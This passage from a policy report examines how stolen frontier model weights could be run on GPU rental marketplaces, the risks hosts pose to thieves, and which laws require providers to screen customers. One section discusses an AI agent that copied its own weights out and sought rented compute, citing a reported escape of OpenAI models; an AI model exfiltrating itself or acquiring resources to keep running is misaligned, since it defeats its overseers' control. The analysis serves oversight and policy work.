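The lack of a publicly reported marketplace case is weak evidence that none has happened. The owner of a hijacked account receives a large bill and calls in a security firm. A thief who pays for a marketplace machine leaves no such victim, and the host and the platform both make money from the rental.

### Alternatives to a marketplace

The table compares five ways to run the earlier example, a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. The purchase price for owned hardware is an assumption.

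| Option | Cost | Scale | Time to start | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace rental | About $23,400 a month per copy | About 25 copies across all platforms | Hours | Host can copy the weights; platform and payment records |
| Owned hardware | About $300,000 per copy, plus electricity | As many servers as the buyer can obtain | Weeks or months | Seller's records; no outside host |
| Ordinary cloud account | 1.4 to 2.6 times Vast.ai's price per H100 | Much larger | Days, if the provider reviews the request | Provider's staff and records |
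| Stolen cloud credentials | Little or nothing to the thief | Large, but only until discovery | Minutes or hours | Victim sees the bill and can cut off access |
| Open-weight model on rented hardware | Same as a stolen model of equal size | Same | Same | Little, because running the model is usually legal |

If electricity costs $1,000 a month, buying a server becomes cheaper than renting one after about 13 months. A thief who expects to use the model for years therefore has a financial reason to buy, as well as a security reason. Marketplaces suit someone who wants to start quickly, can't raise $300,000 or doesn't expect the operation to last.

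**A large state** would gain very little from marketplace capacity. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls* reports leaked comments by Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. By Liang's account, training a frontier model would take 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, and DeepSeek could get only 16,000 of them. Even 16,000 chips is 80 times the 200 GPUs in the middle estimate for marketplaces and networks. The chips aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

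A country short of chips can also get much more computing power abroad than marketplaces offer. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, claimed that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on NVIDIA chips that were either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. If he is right, the same channels could supply the far smaller number of chips needed to run a stolen model.

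Ten or twenty copies could, however, be a real gain for a small, heavily sanctioned state with skilled hackers and few advanced chips. A large state's hackers might also want a server for a single operation, one with no obvious connection to their government. But the case Hultquist described suggests they can already get one by breaking into a company's cloud account.

A criminal group's closest alternative to hosting stolen weights is stolen access to the developer's own service. LB.ua reports that underground sellers offer access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, and that some replace blocked accounts for free. The buyer gets the model at full quality and needs no GPUs, but the developer can monitor use, refuse dangerous requests and block the account. The developer can do none of this with a stolen copy on a rented server unless it finds the server.

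Selling access to a stolen model could pay for the hardware. At Jet Night's price of $60 a month, 390 subscribers would cover the rent on a server with eight H200s. By the earlier estimate, this server can handle about 125 users at once, which would be enough if no more than about a third of subscribers were active at the same time. But the group would have to advertise to hundreds of strangers, any of whom could be an investigator or work for the developer.

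Criminals also seem to lack hardware more than they lack models. Sysdig found attackers targeting access to DeepSeek-V3 within days of its release, even though anyone could download the model's weights for free. A stolen closed model would give such a group better capabilities, but the group would still need somewhere to run it.

**A company using leaked weights.** If someone else stole the weights and published or sold them, a company could run a frontier model without paying for training or buying access from the developer. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) warn in *CloakLM*, a paper on protecting models in rented data centers, that a competitor could serve a stolen model at "negligible marginal cost". The cost is negligible compared with training, but $23,400 a month per copy would still be a noticeable expense for a small company.

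If an established company used leaked weights, its employees, customers or auditors could discover the source of the model, and the developer could sue. It also has legal alternatives, including open-weight models and ordinary subscriptions. Some companies instead train their own models on a closed model's answers, a practice called distillation. US officials have accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this, and call it stealing, but it doesn't require anyone to break into a developer's servers. The companies most likely to use leaked weights are therefore small, short-lived, or based in countries where the developer would struggle to enforce a judgment. A marketplace's low price and light identity checks are advantages for these companies.

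An AI agent that copied its own weights out of a developer's systems without authorization would also need a usable node. Such an agent is less hypothetical than it once was. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that OpenAI's models escaped internal testing and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that, in simplified tests, the leading models of late 2025 were better at obtaining compute and money than at copying themselves and keeping access.

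An agent has no server of its own and no legal identity to give an ordinary cloud provider, so it would depend on other people's accounts, a willing human, or a platform that asks for little identification. It could use an open-weight model for some tasks, but that would not preserve the agent itself. The agent would have to keep paying to keep running. It would pay the same marketplace price as anyone else for a month on eight H200s, and a missed payment would end the rental.

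### What the machine's owner can take

A renter can encrypt the weights during upload and on disk, but the software normally has to decrypt them before the model can run. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that, without special protection, anyone with enough control over the machine can read the weights during inference. That includes whoever runs its operating system and may include someone with physical access.

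Jain and colleagues explain that inference makes weights easier to copy because they stay unchanged in GPU memory while the model runs, and common software arranges them in a regular order. Someone who captures the raw memory contents can therefore work out how the pieces fit together. They wrote about honest developers who rent servers, but a thief who rents one also risks having the host copy the weights, and cannot go to court if it does.

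Confidential computing, an encrypted environment that some machines offer, is a partial answer. Jain and colleagues say that most inference runs without it and that it leaves weights unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes them as encrypted there too. If the weights are unencrypted there, someone with physical access to the machine and the right equipment might still recover them.

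The risk grows with the number of hosts. If each host has an independent probability q of copying or reporting the weights, the chance that at least one of n hosts does so is:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Nobody knows the value of q. If it were 2%, using one host would carry a 2% risk and using 25 hosts a 40% risk. A thief who ran ten copies and moved each to a new host every month would use 120 hosts in a year, if that many were available, and the risk would reach 91%. Using several servers from one host would add much less risk, but it would give that host more to notice.

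The risk that a host will leak the weights deters some thieves more than others, depending on what they want from the model. A state that stole it to get ahead of a rival would lose much of its advantage if a host sold that rival a copy. An extortionist who threatened to publish the weights would lose their leverage if someone else published them first. A criminal reseller also wants some exclusivity, because a second seller would push down the price. These thieves have good reason to keep the weights on hardware they control.

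Someone who intends to publish the weights loses nothing when a host copies them, and a company using weights that have already leaked loses little. Both still risk being reported, because a host who can read the weights can usually also read the user's questions and the model's answers. A record of someone planning a cyberattack might be more useful to the police than the model file.

An agent trying to keep itself running might even benefit from an extra copy. But the host could also shut the agent down, alter it or hand it over to the developer, so an agent on rented hardware would have only limited control over its future.

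For any of this to happen, the host has to look inside the renter's container and recognize the model. Runpod, a GPU cloud company, says in its guide *Keeping Data Secure* that it doesn't actively monitor workloads in the vetted data centers it uses. A particular host may therefore be quite unlikely to discover the model. But the thief can't measure that risk, and one unlucky choice of host is enough to lose control of the weights permanently. A developer could strengthen the deterrent by offering hosts a large reward for reporting stolen copies of its model.

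### Practical limits

The 610 GB file from the earlier example takes about 80 minutes to upload at 1 gigabit per second, or almost 14 hours at 100 megabits per second. If a host withdraws the machine, the renter has to find another and usually upload the file again. A 14-hour upload takes up about 2% of a month-long rental, but more than half of each day for someone who has to move daily.

The risk of interruption depends on the platform and the kind of rental. Runpod promises not to take GPUs from a running customer to serve someone else, but a machine can still break down. Its physical machines typically have four to eight GPUs, and several customers may share a machine. A renter who needs eight GPUs on one machine therefore has to wait for an empty one, even if plenty of single GPUs are available.

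The available servers also differ in memory, the connections between their GPUs, and the number formats they process quickly. A setup that works well on four B200s may need different settings on eight H200s. A skilled operator can handle these differences for one or two copies, but managing ten different servers is a lot of work.

Payment and account records can last long after the rental. Runpod's logs record each action, who took it and which resource they used, and Runpod keeps them for a period that depends on the customer's plan. But the machine's temporary storage is deleted by default when the rental ends. Investigators who arrive late may therefore be able to identify the account that rented the server but not prove that the server ran a stolen model. They would have a better case if the developer had already traced the theft to the account holder.

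### How much this route matters

Marketplaces deserve attention because even one stolen copy could do serious harm. Someone with about $25,000 and no hardware could run 125 agents for a month, out of the developer's sight. The developer couldn't stop them by closing an account, and they could try to remove the model's safeguards. Some serious harms require only a few very good answers, which one server could produce. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that many small deployments could together rival a large one while each stayed too small to attract attention, and that national rules would be less effective if the machines were in different jurisdictions.

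The market is currently too small for that kind of rivalry, since the middle estimate is about 0.3% of one large developer's output. In 2024, when Akash offered 85 A100s, Kembery thought decentralized computing played no significant part in AI. The market's small size is a good reason not to fear a hidden AI company running on marketplaces, but it is little reason to dismiss the danger from one well-used copy.

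Skeptics can argue that anyone capable of stealing weights from a frontier developer can also afford somewhere better to run them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that a thief avoids the cost of training a model but still has to pay for inference. If models come to need much more computing per answer, inference could be most of the total cost for anyone using the model at large scale. If marketplaces became stricter, customers might also go elsewhere, as Kembery expected privacy-minded users to do.

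The person who runs a stolen model may not be the one who stole it. In the trade in stolen cloud access, some people already break in while others sell to users, and stolen weights could pass through a similar market or leak publicly. Inference costs are a bigger obstacle for someone who wants to match a leading company's scale than for a criminal group, which may need only one or two servers. A renter who needs a whole H200 server has far fewer other places to go than one who needs a gaming card, although independent providers would still offer many alternatives.

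The hardest skeptical argument to answer is that open-weight models are free, and renting hardware for them requires no theft and little secrecy. Transformer judged in July 2026 that Kimi K3 still lagged behind the best American models, so a stolen copy of one of those would have some advantage, though compressing it to 4 bits might remove part of it. A stolen model on a marketplace is therefore most dangerous when it is far ahead of open models at something harmful and keeps that lead after compression.

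## Which present laws require these providers to screen customers?

Of the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China, only China seems to have a law in force that requires cloud providers to establish the real identity of every customer, including one who rents a single server. The US government proposed a similar requirement for foreign customers in January 2024 but does not appear to have issued a final rule. A newer US rule, in force since November 19, 2026, requires some data center operators abroad to look into who owns their customers, but its threshold is equivalent to about 95 eight-GPU servers. US sanctions forbid business with certain people, whatever the size of the rental, but largely leave companies to decide how to identify their customers.

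### The US proposal of January 2024

In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to write rules making US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed these rules three years later in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The bureau explained that foreign hackers were renting servers from American companies, using them for theft and espionage, and then quickly moving to others. Some could rent through foreign resellers who kept no record of their identity, so a court order to the American company might not identify them.

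The 2021 order defines IaaS broadly, as a service that provides processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. Free trials, virtual machines and whole physical servers all count. A rented eight-GPU server would clearly fit, and so would a single rented gaming card. A service that only lets customers send questions to a model the provider has installed would normally fall outside the definition.

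The duty would have applied to any US person offering IaaS. An American marketplace company would therefore probably have had to comply, even though other people own the machines it lists, while a marketplace run from another country would not.

Each provider would have needed a customer identification program, meaning procedures for collecting and verifying information about foreign customers. The 2021 order lists the main records: name, address, email, phone number, the IP addresses used, and the means and source of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet address. Marketplaces already hold much of this information, so the main addition would have been a verified name. Companies that commented on an earlier notice told the department that providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method but otherwise had no common practice.

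American customers would have been exempt from this verification, so the program would have depended on how well providers could tell them from foreign customers. The department planned to let each provider adapt its procedures to its size, complexity and risk.

American providers would also have had to make sure their foreign resellers verified foreign customers. Without that duty, an independent provider such as GMI Cloud, which sells through resellers, could check a foreign reseller thoroughly and still know nothing about the person using the GPUs.

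The Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider from the identity checks after finding that its program against abuse followed security best practices. To apply, the provider would describe the program in writing. The exemption could cover the whole company, one type of account or a foreign reseller. Such a program suits spam and network attacks better than stolen models, which may cause no complaints, so an exempt provider hosting a stolen model might have neither an alert nor the customer's verified name.

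The proposal would also have required a provider to tell the department when a foreign customer used its machines to train a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. Running a stolen model would not have triggered a report, because it involves no training. Retraining the model to remove its safeguards might have triggered one, depending on the technical conditions the Secretary set.

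Some commenters on the earlier notice doubted that these requirements would work, since capable hackers know how to get past identity checks. Others warned that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries. The first objection is strongest for states and organized criminals, but even they would have to obtain and maintain a convincing identity, which takes more effort than opening an email account. The second applies less to whole servers with the newest GPUs than to ordinary cloud services, because fewer sellers have those servers.

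Comments on the proposal closed on April 29, 2024, but it has no legal force until the department finalizes it. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which was the basis for the training reports and for requiring foreign resellers to check identities. The main duty to identify foreign customers rests on the 2021 order, which the revocation left in place. The 2021 order also mentions people who sublease computing power, so the department may still have some authority over resale. It could therefore finish a narrower version of the rule without a new order or law.

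### Who needs a license under the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with a different problem. Companies in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that they could rent them in data centers elsewhere. As an interim final rule, the new rule already applies while the bureau collects comments. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

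Section 744.24, a new section of the export regulations, is the part that concerns customers. It requires a license to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center that the exporter knows is providing or will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

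The same requirement applies to moving chips between foreign countries and to transfers within a foreign country. The bureau can treat a change of use as a transfer even if no chip moves. For example, if a data center in Japan buys 1,000 H200s for Japanese customers and a year later wants to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company, the operator needs a license first. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the hardware, and that foreign data centers run by American companies get no exception. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the section as a control on operators of advanced chips outside the United States.

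Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such companies must get a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date.

Section 744.24, unlike the 2024 reports, doesn't depend on whether the customer is training a model or running one. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement. A language model that writes text could not qualify, because the definition excludes systems that generate new content.

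### Knowledge and customer records

A supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. In US export law, this includes being aware of a high probability of that use, so a supplier can't protect itself by declining to ask. Under a note to section 744.24, quoted in part in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the supplier must obtain information about the foreign data center's know-your-customer checks and be able to hand it over. Those checks must cover whether people or companies in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier has knowledge unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

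The rule makes chip suppliers responsible for making sure that data centers screen their customers. A data center that refuses may find it hard to buy more chips, which could be a stronger incentive than a small fine. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers must also warn buyers that changing to the restricted use later will require a license, so a small provider abroad will hear about customer screening when it buys its first server.

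However, a provider with one eight-H200 server can't exceed the threshold by itself, whoever its customers are, so its supplier should be able to rule out the restricted use from the size of the business. Suppliers may still send every buyer the same questionnaire, because that is easier than deciding who is exempt.

The checks concern ownership and headquarters, so many of the customers likely to run a stolen model would pass them, including a criminal group in Europe or an American company using leaked weights. The rule refers to companies, so it does not clearly cover an individual who rents a server in their own name, even in an arms-embargoed country. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses the rule as part of the competition between the United States and China, which fairly describes its purpose.

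Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also counts computing power rented by a customer from another country if that customer trains advanced models for a company in one of these countries or provides such models to it. A European reseller offering a stolen model to Chinese companies could therefore fall within the rule if it rented enough computing power.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

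The threshold is 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP), added up across all the advanced chips the covered companies have access to. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The threshold therefore equals about 758 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers.

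A server with eight H100s has a TPP of 126,656, about 1% of the threshold. The table shows the same calculation for hardware that can run the earlier example, a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits.

| Hardware for one copy | TPP | Share of threshold | Copies possible without exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s | 126,656 | 1.1% | 94 |
| Four B200s | 144,000 | 1.2% | 83 |
| Two servers with eight H100s each | 253,312 | 2.1% | 47 |
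| Eight B200s | 288,000 | 2.4% | 41 |

A Chinese company could therefore rent 94 servers with eight H200s each from one foreign data center without anyone needing a license under section 744.24, if that center had no other covered customers. At 125 agents per server and the marketplace prices given earlier, those servers would run 11,750 agents for about $2.2 million a month. The middle estimate for marketplaces and networks is 25 usable nodes, so 94 servers would be nearly four times as many.

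WilmerHale nevertheless calls the threshold notably low, and it is low for the cloud industry. The AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden-era export rule that the new rule replaces, would have let each buyer import 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license. A limit of about 758 H100s is a serious obstacle to someone training a frontier model, which takes thousands of chips, but not to someone who only wants to run a model.

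TPP is also an imperfect guide to what a server can run, because it measures computing speed but not memory. An H100 and an H200 have the same TPP, but the example model barely fits on eight H100s and fits comfortably on eight H200s.

### Does a network of separate hosts count as one data center?

The threshold can apply to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links may be purely digital, so data centers in different countries could count together. Without this provision, an operator could stay under the threshold by dividing a large customer's work among several sites.

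Machines on Vast.ai don't fit this description well. The hosts share a search page and a billing system, but they don't balance work among themselves, and a renter's software stays on one machine unless the renter moves it. Akash's hosts bid against one another for each order, so it is hard to describe them as acting as a unified whole.

The argument for linking is stronger when the platform decides where work goes. Akash's AI service, for example, answers customers' requests without expecting them to choose individual GPUs. If it spreads those requests across several hosts, a regulator could reasonably say that it runs the machines as a pool. The same could be true of a platform that combines GPUs from several owners into a cluster for one customer.

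A renter could also link two owners' servers by splitting one model across them. The owners might not know about each other, so it would be odd to hold either responsible for the total. The bureau could settle these cases in its final rule. It is also far from clear that a spare room with one server is a data center.

Whether a whole marketplace counts as one data center currently makes little difference for a stolen model. Even if it did count as one, only the computing power used by companies from Macau and the arms-embargoed countries would count toward the limit. If the 25 free nodes in the middle estimate each had eight H200s, they would add up to 3.2 million TPP, about a quarter of the limit. Treating the marketplace as one data center would matter for a platform that already had many Chinese business customers, because one more Chinese company renting a single server could take the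 total over the limit.

### Chips that never left the United States

Section 744.24 doesn't cover machines in the United States, because it applies only to exports, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* interprets the section this way, and the rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers".

The renter's location matters less than the server's. Hydra Host had servers with eight H200s available in India, Japan and Washington. The new section could apply to the servers in India and Japan but not to those in Washington, even if the same company in Beijing rented all of them. Of the seven Vast.ai hosts with H200s or B200s that Thunder Compute found in the United States and Canada, it could apply only to those in Canada.

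The 2024 proposal applied to American providers with foreign customers, so it would have covered much of what the 2026 rule leaves out. Because only the 2026 rule is in force, a US marketplace that rents a US host's server to a foreign customer has no general federal duty to verify the customer's identity.

### An older rule that might catch a single server

Another section of the export regulations, 744.23, has no TPP threshold for this purpose. Since 2023 it has required a license to export advanced computing hardware "for an entity" with its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The bureau now says that this requirement has always applied when such a company remotely used more than 50% of a data center's computing power.

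On a literal reading, section 744.23 could cover a Chinese company's rental of all eight GPUs from a host with only one server, because the company would be using 100% of the host's capacity. The same company could rent hundreds of GPUs from a large data center without reaching 50% of its capacity.

The literal reading is harder to apply to a host who bought the server before meeting the customer, because the section concerns exports made on a company's behalf and the host didn't import the server for that customer. It fits better if the host ordered the server for a customer it already had. The bureau probably had much larger arrangements in mind, but a foreign host with one major Chinese customer would be wise to ask a lawyer.

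The 2026 rule also requires licenses for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Shipments to buyers with an American headquarters or parent are excluded if the supplier files monthly reports. The license requirement may slow the growth of small providers in those five countries, but it only regulates who gets the chips. Later rentals fall under section 744.24.

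A January 2026 chip rule in the Federal Register comes closer to requiring screening directly. One condition for licensed exports of certain chips to China and Macau is that the buyer use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A buyer there may have to screen people who want to rent even one server. The condition applies only to chips sold under those licenses and is meant to keep out prohibited users, most of whom have nothing to do with stolen models.

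### Model weights and the dispute over authority

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also added an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, under the classification 4E091, so sending them abroad could have required a license. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the classification.

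The removal changes little for the thief, who was already breaking the law by stealing the weights, but it could matter more for a host or platform. The government could have used export law against a foreign host that knowingly received a controlled file, without proving that the host took part in the theft. Prosecutors now have to rely on other laws, such as those on trade secrets and computer crime.

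The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale quotes earlier guidance in which the bureau said providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export regulations, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. The bureau also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation. The bureau can reply that section 744.24 regulates chips and what their owners do with them, and that export law has long restricted how buyers use sensitive goods. This argument is reasonable when a supplier ships new chips to a data center, but weaker when an operator accepts a new customer and nothing is shipped.

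The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. WilmerHale takes it as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule at all. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about the legality of past rentals "contestable". Companies would be taking a considerable risk if they broke the rule expecting a court to strike it down, especially since the Export Control Reform Act, the main US export law, excludes most of the usual court review of federal rules.

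The Remote Access Security Act, the bill that the bureau supported, passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but WilmerHale reported on November 18 that it had not become law. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. The bill would settle much of the argument about authority by letting the department control access to chips over a network. Depending on how the department used that power, its controls could cover chips inside the United States. The Chip Security Act, a bill about tracking exported chips, would not cover those. Neither bill would by itself require a marketplace to check a renter's identity.

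### Sanctions apply to a rental of any size

US sanctions forbid American people and companies from doing business with anyone on the government's lists, with companies at least half owned by listed people, and with most people in a few heavily sanctioned places. There is no minimum transaction size, so a host in Ohio who rents a gaming PC to a sanctioned person for a dollar can break the law. The host can face a civil penalty even without knowing who the renter was. The maximum is more than $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, though penalties for small, honest mistakes are usually much lower.

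The law doesn't prescribe identity checks for GPU companies the way banking law does for banks. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces sanctions, encourages companies to choose checks that suit their risks. Asking customers only for an email address and a card therefore doesn't in itself break sanctions law. A platform breaks the law when it serves a customer barred by sanctions, and weak checks may then increase the penalty.

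BitPay, which now processes cryptocurrency payments for Vast.ai, agreed in 2021 to pay $507,375 because people in Iran, North Korea, Cuba and other sanctioned places had used its service to buy from merchants. BitPay screened the merchants, but it didn't use the IP addresses and other location data it had on buyers to block these payments. A GPU marketplace keeps similar records, so it would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known where a renter was.

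Of these US rules, only sanctions clearly apply to the rental of a single server today. They could stop a North Korean hacking group that used its real name and location, but such a group is unlikely to do so. They don't stop a criminal or a company with leaked weights if neither is on a sanctions list.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

**The European Union** has no general requirement that cloud companies verify their customers' identities. Its main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, requires cloud and data center companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. It generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, probably including many independent GPU providers. NIS2 does include a form of identity checking, but it applies to people who register internet domain names, not to those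 who rent servers.

The Digital Services Act is more relevant to marketplaces, but its identity checks cover sellers. An online marketplace where consumers buy from businesses must collect each business's name, contact details, identification and payment account details, and must try to verify them. A GPU marketplace with consumers in the EU might have to do this for professional hosts, but would not have to do it for renters. Small companies are exempt under the same staff and financial limits.

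EU sanctions have no such exemption. Since October 2025 they have also restricted high-performance computing and AI services for the Russian government and companies established in Russia. A provider in the EU therefore needs some way to recognize those customers, even when it rents out only one server.

**The United Kingdom's** 2018 network security regulations cover cloud services, but they exempt small and micro businesses and concern the provider's own security rather than its customers. A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed to add data centers with a capacity of at least one megawatt, enough for about 100 eight-GPU servers at 10 kilowatts each. The added duties would not include checking who rents the servers. British sanctions apply to companies of any size, and since 2022 the government has been able to fine a company even if it didn't know it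 was breaking them.

**China** goes much further. Its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires providers of cloud services and server hosting, among others, to obtain each customer's real identity and to refuse service to anyone who won't give it. The law has no exemption for small firms or small rentals, so it would apply to one node or even one GPU. It is also part of a wider system of real-name registration that makes it easier for the state to monitor what people do online, and other governments would have to weigh that drawback before copying it. China's rule shows that identifying every cloud customer is possible, but it does not show much about how often customers use borrowed or stolen identities. It also has little practical effect on a marketplace in another country.

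The next table compares these rules for a customer who rents one usable node.

| Rule | Who is bound | Size threshold | Is one rented node caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US IaaS proposal of 2024, not in force | US providers and, through them, foreign resellers | None | It would have been, for foreign customers |
| US section 744.24 | Chip suppliers and operators of data centers abroad | More than 12,000,000 TPP for companies from Macau or arms-embargoed countries | Not by itself |
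| US section 744.23, as the bureau reads it | Chip suppliers and others who transfer chips abroad | More than 50% of a data center's computing power | Possibly, if the host has little other capacity |
| US license condition of January 2026 | Buyers of certain licensed chips in China and Macau | None stated in the condition | Yes, on those chips |
| Remote Access Security Act, not law | Depends on later rules | Depends on later rules | Not by the bill alone |
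| US sanctions | All US people and companies | None | Yes, if the customer is sanctioned; no set identity check |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Cloud and data center companies | Generally 50 employees or more than €10 million | No identity check |
| EU Digital Services Act | Marketplaces where consumers buy from businesses | Small companies exempt | No; identifies hosts only |
| UK network security regulations | Cloud companies | Small companies exempt | No identity check |
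| EU and UK sanctions | People and companies under EU or UK jurisdiction | None | Yes, if the customer is sanctioned; no set identity check |
| China's law against telecom and online fraud | Cloud and hosting companies in China | None | Yes |

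## On whom could a screening duty be placed?

The best candidate for a screening duty is the company that opens the renter's account and takes the payment, because it already deals with the renter and can end the rental. Some rentals on blockchain networks involve no such company, and the machine's owner is then the only party certain to be able to stop the rental. Data centers, payment firms and chip makers can put pressure on platforms and hosts, but they rarely know who is using a particular machine.

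### What each party knows and could refuse

A screening duty could be placed on the marketplace company, which has the renter's account, login history and rental records, and can refuse to open an account or rent out a server. Its payment firm has more information about the renter. A government may be unable to inspect or fine a company abroad, but it could forbid hosts in its own country to list machines on marketplaces that don't identify renters. This would work better for large servers than for gaming PCs, because a few professional hosts seem to own most of the large servers.

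The company or foundation behind a token network may know nothing about a renter who deals with the network directly. But it writes the software that hosts run, so it could add a setting, on by default, that refuses unverified renters. Hosts could turn the setting off, but many would probably leave it on.

Some networks have no company, only a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), which makes decisions by token vote. In 2023, a federal court in California ruled that Ooki DAO, which ran a trading protocol, was an unincorporated association that a regulator could sue. The court fined it about $640,000 and ordered it to shut down its website. Nobody had appeared to defend the case, so the ruling is a weak precedent, and a fine on anonymous token holders is hard to collect. Still, the ruling suggests that a network can't escape a legal duty just by handing control to its token holders.

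The operator of a network's website sees logins, IP addresses and any card payments made there. It can turn customers away, but only from the website. In April 2022, for example, the developers of Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace, blocked sanctioned wallets from its website, but the underlying software stayed open to everyone. Several websites can also serve the same network, so if one operator has to screen customers, they may switch to another operator in a different country.

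Only the host can directly shut down its machine, and it can do so at any time. But a marketplace host usually doesn't know the renter's name. A law could require hosts to check renters themselves, but renters would then be sending their passports to hundreds of strangers, some of them hobbyists. It would be safer for one specialist firm to check a renter and issue a digital credential. On Akash, the host's software evaluates each order before bidding, so it could ignore orders from wallets without a credential. The host wouldn't need to see the renter's documents, and the firm could reveal the renter's name if a court ordered it to.

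A data center operator knows the host whose server it houses, because the host pays it for space and power. It can disconnect the server, but it normally has no contract with the renter and no reason to know that the renter exists. It could require hosts to use only platforms that identify customers. For a server in someone's garage, the nearest equivalents are the electricity and internet companies, which know even less about the server and who uses it.

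Payment firms know who pays and which business receives the money, but not which machine the customer rents. Their main power is over the platform. In 2021, Mastercard announced that banks serving adult-content websites had to make sure the sites verified the identity of people who uploaded material. No law required Mastercard to do this. Card companies could set a similar condition for GPU platforms, including foreign ones. A platform that refused would lose its card customers, though it could still accept cryptocurrency.

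Some cryptocurrencies are also issued by a company. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer aims to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar. Major issuers can freeze coins in a particular wallet, and a 2025 US law, the GENIUS Act, requires regulated issuers to be able to do so under a lawful order. An issuer might therefore stop a renter from spending frozen coins on computing. Akash's protocol issues its own credit, ACT, so there seems to be no outside issuer to receive an order.

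Chip makers and their resellers know who first bought a chip and can refuse to sell more to that buyer. But they have no contract with later renters and often lose track of a chip after resale. Their influence comes mainly from the conditions they can put on sales to cloud companies.

### Who could stop one particular rental?

Suppose investigators learn that a stolen model is running on one server, and they have the machine's number on Vast.ai or the lease record on Akash. On Vast.ai, they would go to the company, which can match the number to a host and an account, end the rental and preserve its records. If the company didn't respond, the host or its data center could disconnect the machine. Going through a payment firm would be much slower, because refusing the renter's next card payment doesn't cancel credit already bought.

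On Akash, the lease record shows only account addresses, but investigators could use an audited host's published details to find out whom to ask to close the lease. If the host is a Homenode member, Overclock Labs, the company that develops Akash, should have a name and an email address for it. A host with neither an audit nor Homenode membership may be much harder to find, although its server must have an internet address that renters can reach.

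Overclock Labs may also be able to close some leases. Services that accept cards often hold a wallet for the customer, and a company that controls the wallet can cancel any lease made with it. If the renter controls the wallet, the company probably can't close the lease by itself. Token holders could vote to change the software, but a vote takes days and would be a clumsy way to stop one customer.

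Validators, the computers that add transactions to a blockchain, could try to block the renter's payments, but experience with Tornado Cash suggests that this works poorly. After the US government sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, many of the businesses that assemble Ethereum's blocks left out its transactions, but others included them, so most transactions were delayed rather than stopped.

A lease ends when its deposit runs out. Akash's minimum deposit of about $5 would pay for an eight-H100 server for less than 15 minutes at the network's average price. Running the server for a month costs about $16,000, so the renter has to keep bringing in money. Investigators could try to trace the renter through a cryptocurrency exchange, but that could take longer than closing the lease.

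| Who could act | Rental on Vast.ai | Rental on Akash |
|---|---|---|
| Company behind the platform | Can end the rental and close the account | Can end it if the company controls the renter's wallet |
| Website operator | Same company | Can close the web account; the lease may continue |
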